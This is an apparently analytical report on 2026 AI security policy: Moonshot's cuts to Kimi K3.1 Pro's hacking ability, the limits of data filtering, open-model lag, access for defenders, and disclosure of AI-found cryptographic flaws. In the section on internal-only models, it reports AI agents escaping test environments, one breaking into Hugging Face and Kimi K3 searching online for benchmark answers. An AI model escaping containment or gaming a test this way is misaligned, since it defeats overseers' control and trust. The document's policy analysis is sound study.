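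| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points without the cuts, which removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The released model is therefore still far better at hacking than K3. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July the British and American government institutes gave K3 an overall hacking score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the best American models. Those scores come from a different test, but K3's successor has probably closed much of the gap to the American models of July.

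An attacker could also make up for the cuts by making more attempts. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would succeed on about 42% of single attempts and the uncut model on about 54%. Five attempts with the released model would then be more likely to succeed at least once than three with the uncut one. But tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may now be unable to do a few of them however many times it tries.

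The cuts look more useful when one compares K3.1 Pro with other open models. The uncut version would have scored 4.8 points above DeepSeek's model, but the released version scored 4.7 points below it. By this test, Moonshot avoided raising the level of hacking skill already available in models that anyone could download.

Moonshot's stated aim was looser. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company does not want its open weights to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that Moonshot considered K3.1 Pro acceptable partly because it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This comparison uses closed models as the baseline, although they have safeguards that public weights lack.

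Moonshot may have had other reasons for caution. AsiaOne notes that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools for finding flaws. Outsiders cannot tell whether the proposal influenced Moonshot. The company did publish a comparison of its model with and without the main safeguard, which few developers have done.

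### What removing training data can and cannot do

Removing data from a model's training set gives longer-lasting protection than training the model to refuse, because someone who has the weights cannot recover missing knowledge by deleting a filter or getting around its refusals.

The best evidence comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. To filter out this material, it flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a classifier to select which of them to remove.

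The researchers then acted as attackers and tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, or fragments of words. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The filtering did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities.

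This was a large improvement on earlier methods, but the attack still took little computation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the whole attack needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one high-end processor can do in less than a day. A determined group could use much more computing power. Retraining K3.1 Pro would take far more computation because it has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so its size provides some protection against casual attackers.

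O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might do. More filtering would not prevent this, because it only limits what a model learns in training.

Both limits matter more for hacking than for biology. An attacker's AI agent normally has access to the target program and can look up how similar attacks worked. Descriptions of old flaws, often with working exploits, are public, so an attacker has plenty of material for retraining a model.

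Hacking also depends heavily on skills that a developer wants to keep. To exploit a flaw, a model has to follow how a program uses its memory and notice a case the programmer overlooked. It uses the same skills to find ordinary bugs. Moonshot could remove lessons about attacks, but it could not remove those skills without making K3.1 Pro a worse programmer. That probably explains much of why the effect was modest at Moonshot and strong in the biology experiment.

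The timing of the filtering may explain some of the rest. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training began. Moonshot started from K3 and filtered only the data for later stages of training, so it could not remove what K3 had already learned. K3's weights were also public, so an attacker could train K3 further on hacking without using the new model.

Moonshot tested the model as released. A worst-case fine-tuning test, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, would also measure how cheaply someone could restore the missing 9.5 points. The cuts affect defenders too, because a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is less useful for showing a company which of its flaws are dangerous.

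### How many months a restriction buys

Anthropic's approach works only until an equally skilled model is available without restrictions, so its value depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and the release of the weights of an open model that matches it. On 4 November, the open model K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, 64 days after Fable 5.1's release. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

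The lag therefore grows by a day each day and drops when someone publishes a stronger open model, so an average is a better guide than any single date. Epoch AI calculates this average for general ability since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of tasks models can complete. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with those on tests with secret questions.

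| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 4 November | General ability of K3.1 Pro | 2 months |
| Raschka, 3 December | General ability of K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret tests | 8 to 10 months |
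| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The secret tests suggest that public scores overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because developers prepare for tests they can see. Barry's estimate is the most relevant to a decision about hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated it in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before Moonshot published the new weights, so the gap may have narrowed since then.

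A lag of six to seven months after 7 April would end between early October and early November. Comparing models' general ability gives a similar date. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 211 days after Project Glasswing began, and by Raschka's measure the model had by then passed Fable 5. Since Fable 5 comes from a successor to Mythos Preview, seven months is a reasonable estimate of the head start, though K3.1 Pro may still be weaker than Mythos Preview at hacking.

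Early access lengthens defenders' head start. If a developer gives defenders a model two months before the public gets it, and an open model catches up four months after the public release, defenders have a six-month head start. But forecasts of when the head start will end are unreliable. Fortune reported in July that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

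Seven months is enough time to repair a browser but not to replace old equipment in a hospital. Attackers can still exploit a repaired flaw until people install the update. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 worked backwards from repairs that had not yet reached users and built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the cost at about $1,000 per version.

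### The case for defenders outside the group

By June Anthropic had given access to about 50 organisations and was adding about 150 more. Millions of other organisations also have software to protect. A strong argument for starting with these partners is that they make operating systems, browsers and cloud services that nearly everyone uses, so their fixes also protect people who have never used the model.

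It doesn't help an organisation whose weakness is in its own software. Suppose a hospital depends on a booking system that a contractor wrote 20 years ago. No partner will search that system for flaws, because no partner uses it. The hospital can ask Fable for help, but its safeguards may block the most useful tests. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including neglected old systems. The hospital could also keep its code private by running an open model itself, if it could afford the hardware.

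The choice of partners also raises questions of fairness. A security company inside the programme can serve customers better than a rival outside it, and organisations that aren't invited have no way to apply. Foreign organisations can lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct, as they did after the American export order.

Landolt and colleagues found that a defender does best by getting a model before the public does, but their game has only one defender. In practice there are many defenders, and those outside the programme may not get an equally capable model until criminals do. They would have less time, and often less expertise, than the programme's partners had.

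But each additional user adds risk. If each organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. These failures would be less serious than a leak of the weights, because Anthropic can close a compromised account, but they are a reason to check security before widening access.

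An open release makes the model available to a hospital and to people trying to break into its systems. The hospital needs staff who can run the model, understand its findings and repair the software without interrupting care, while an attacker needs one flaw that still works. Free access to the model therefore helps an organisation less if it lacks staff than if it lacks tools.

In October, a wave of serious flaws became public within days, and people began to call the month "Black October". This gave even supporters of open models second thoughts. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, asked in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) whether the danger had arrived sooner than expected. He took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that defenders were responding and the system was working. Both closed and open models were good at finding flaws by then, so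 the episode does not show how much open models added to the risk.

The most defensible policy seems to be giving access first to the makers of shared software, then widening it quickly so that hospitals and small companies get some of the head start. Anthropic widened access after eight weeks, but only to about 200 organisations. Once an open model is equally good at hacking, keeping other organisations out mainly protects the company's control over its own product.

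### Models that stay inside the company

Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that staff at both companies were debating whether to restrict release further and keep future leading models for internal use only. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and the more powerful models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release the strongest models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

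Restricting a model to internal use prevents nearly all misuse by customers, because they have no access to it. Vetting and monitoring users protect against people who give a model harmful instructions, but these measures depend on the model doing roughly what people ask. If it does something harmful that nobody requested, it makes little difference whether the user is a criminal or a trusted engineer.

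This has already happened with weaker models. OpenAI's agents escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face without anyone outside the company misusing them. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online. Both incidents happened during tests, so checks on customers would not have prevented them.

A model used internally may have better opportunities to do damage than one released to the public. Engineers want it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor, so they have reasons to connect it to the company's most valuable systems. The company therefore has to start protecting against the model internally, by limiting what it can reach, monitoring it closely, and being willing to turn it off or stop training it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that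 the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Keeping models internal also has drawbacks. Outside researchers cannot test them, and partners in a programme like Project Glasswing cannot use them to prepare for the next open model. Only the company benefits from the most capable AI, which increases the concentration of power that critics of closed models have feared since 2016. Bostrom's argument about races applies too, because a company with close rivals will struggle to keep its best product off the market for long.

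If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped releasing their best models, the public would also find it harder to see how far AI had advanced. Raschka compares open models only with publicly available closed models, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In that comparison, open models would appear to catch up even while the real gap was growing.

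## Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in 2026: what was published and what was withheld

A company that doesn't release its strongest model can still publish what the model discovers. Outsiders can check a mathematical proof, for example, without using the model that found it. But a discovery may be a way to break cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages private and shows who sent them. AI models made discoveries of both kinds in 2026, and their developers had to decide which ones to publish.

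When the discoveries came, engineers were already replacing much of the world's cryptography because a large enough quantum computer could break it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved replacements, known as post-quantum standards, and is considering more.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was one of the candidates. It is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message is authentic. Its designers included researchers in Leiden, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). On 28 July Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on it.

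HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos found an attack on it using about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength, so users would need keys twice as long for the same security. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to break, but doubling their keys would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

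Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It then published a full paper with working demonstration code. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com (2026).

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no systems for attackers to break or users to replace. NIST publishes its candidates so that people will look for such flaws. An attack on an earlier candidate, SIKE, took an hour on a laptop.

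Publishing the HAWK attack in full also let other people check it, since anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key. On the same day, Anthropic published an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Mythos found that attack in a week, but it was much harder to confirm, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

Anthropic did not release the model, as the cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw that attackers could immediately use against real systems. Within about four months, it had to make a similar decision itself.

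### The unnamed weaknesses of December

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA explained that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out a threat to a few important targets.

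Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued their own statement. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings. Constantin (2026) wrote on 6 December that the statement confirmed an earlier Financial Times report.

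Outsiders cannot test these claims as they could test the attack on HAWK. The best confirmation so far comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying that the discovery is "new" and "valid" and concerns algorithms in use. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. His agency has the expertise to assess it and does not sell AI models, but it learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels and has not published its reasoning.

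### Why the two cases led to different decisions

Shevlane and Dafoe's test leads to different conclusions for HAWK, for the cryptography in use, and for a set of results that Anthropic published on 30 November about the lattice mathematics behind several post-quantum standards.

Anthropic had shared the lattice results with outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by some of them, explains that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards.

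| Question | HAWK | Lattice standards | Unnamed cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does a fix exist? | Choose another candidate | None needed yet | Switch to post-quantum standards |
| How long will the fix take? | No time | Not applicable | Months to years |
| Would others find the flaw? | Perhaps, though reviewers had missed it | Others will probably improve the attack | Two companies found weaknesses separately |
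| What did the developers publish? | The method and code | The mathematical results | A warning |

The speed of the fix varies widely. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and many people will get it through automatic updates. But Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that military and intelligence agencies may have to keep equipment running for decades.

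In July, Green argued that AI had become good at breaking cryptography at almost the best possible time, because the world was already changing its cryptographic algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the mathematical problems cryptographers rely on.

New cryptography can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned in a press release that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). If a flaw affects encryption, someone who learns in 2031 how to exploit it could read a message intercepted in 2026. This is a reason to withhold the attack method for as long as the old messages remain sensitive, even after everyone has switched to new cryptography.

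### How much a second discovery weakens secrecy

If two companies can find such weaknesses separately, others with similar models probably can too. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". Secrecy may therefore only delay attackers, but the delay gives people time to replace vulnerable systems.

Suppose the replacement takes *T* years at a steady pace. If the companies published the method today, each system would be exposed until its replacement, for an average of *T*/2 years. If they kept it secret, the exposure would begin only when a hostile group found the method. Suppose that such groups find it at an average rate of *λ* per year. The share of the exposure that secrecy prevents is then

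(2/λT) × [1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/λT]

The middle column below gives this share if replacement takes four years. The last column gives it if secrecy makes people take the threat less seriously and replacement takes six years as a result.

| Average time until a hostile group finds the method | Change in exposure from secrecy, same four years | Change in exposure from secrecy, delayed to six years |
|---|---|---|
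| 10 years | −88% | −74% |
| 2 years | −57% | −18% |
| 1 year | −38% | +8% |
| 6 months | −22% | +27% |

A second discovery is a reason to expect a hostile group to find the method sooner, which makes secrecy less valuable. But even if a hostile group would take only a year on average, secrecy prevents 38% of the exposure, provided the replacement stays on schedule. If secrecy slows the replacement so that it takes six years, it does slightly more harm than good. A developer that withholds a method therefore has to persuade people to act without seeing the evidence.

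The example probably understates the benefit of secrecy, because it treats discovery by one hostile group as equivalent to publication. A foreign intelligence service that found the method would probably keep it secret, whereas publication would also give it to criminals. But the example also omits ways publication could help defenders, such as by letting more cryptographers check whether the replacements have related flaws.

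Outsiders can't tell which row of the table is closest to reality, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the dates of their discoveries or said whether they found the same weakness. If the discoveries were a week apart, another company may be close behind. A gap of several months would suggest that there is more time before another company catches up. If both companies found the same weakness, that would be strong evidence that others could find it. If they found different ones, each might be harder to rediscover, but there would probably be more still to find.

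### What a warning gives away

Shevlane argued that selective disclosure works better for facts than for practical knowledge. The December warning fits that argument well, because an organisation can replace its cryptography without learning how to break it. Still, rivals learn from a warning that there is something worth looking for, which is the attention hazard Ovadya and Whittlestone described in 2019.

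Advice on what to replace can reveal more. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites. The same day, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from this advice that a common size of elliptic-curve cryptography was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

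Hurst drew a less confident conclusion from the same list, because the NSA's earlier rules had already preferred the alternatives. Hurst thought the public wording could not settle the question and that organisations should move to the new standards either way. This is close to the best result a vague warning can achieve, because defenders know what to do and attackers are still unsure where to look.

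But the warning also caused confusion. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that mixed messages from government and industry left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger. Anthropic's lattice results appeared two days before the NSA's warning, so people could easily confuse the two. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. The companies might have avoided some of this if they had issued their statement with the NSA's warning instead of three days later.

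Telling the NSA about the flaws also raises a problem. A software maker normally wants to repair flaws in its own product, but the NSA could also exploit them, because it intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. There is no public evidence that it has used these findings, but other governments have reason to ask, especially those without Britain's access to American intelligence. Whitehouse said that questions about why the details were still secret were "for NSA", which suggests that the decision was not the companies' alone.

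Both companies are also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This may slow someone trying to repeat the discovery, but independent cryptographers need similar help to test the replacements. In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies could reduce this conflict by giving vetted cryptographers fuller access, much as Anthropic already does for some security work with Mythos.

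The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Such results would help people choose replacements without giving attackers a working method. The group also recommended designing systems so that engineers can quickly swap one algorithm for another. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) calls this ability the real measure of readiness. Faster replacement would shorten how long anyone has to rely on secrecy.

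### Publishing mathematics without the model

OpenAI, by contrast, posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (2026). It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project (2026) found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

Withholding the model does little to prevent people from checking the results, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how it was found. But without access to the model, outsiders can't measure how often it succeeds. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, which implies that it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Outsiders can't repeat that test or try the model on problems that OpenAI did not choose.

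One of those problems could be how to break a widely used cipher. Publishing the results without the model lets mathematicians use the proofs while OpenAI decides what the model works on next. This arrangement resembles structured access, except that outsiders receive finished results and cannot send requests.

The precaution is incomplete, because a published theorem can help someone attack cryptography. Later in October OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The Cryptography Incident Review Group notes that recent attacks on some kinds of lattice cryptography use this result. The group does not regard the attacks as a reason to delay the move to post-quantum standards, but they show how quickly pure mathematics can become relevant to security. A developer that plans to publish hundreds of proofs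 at once has good reason to ask cryptographers to review them first.
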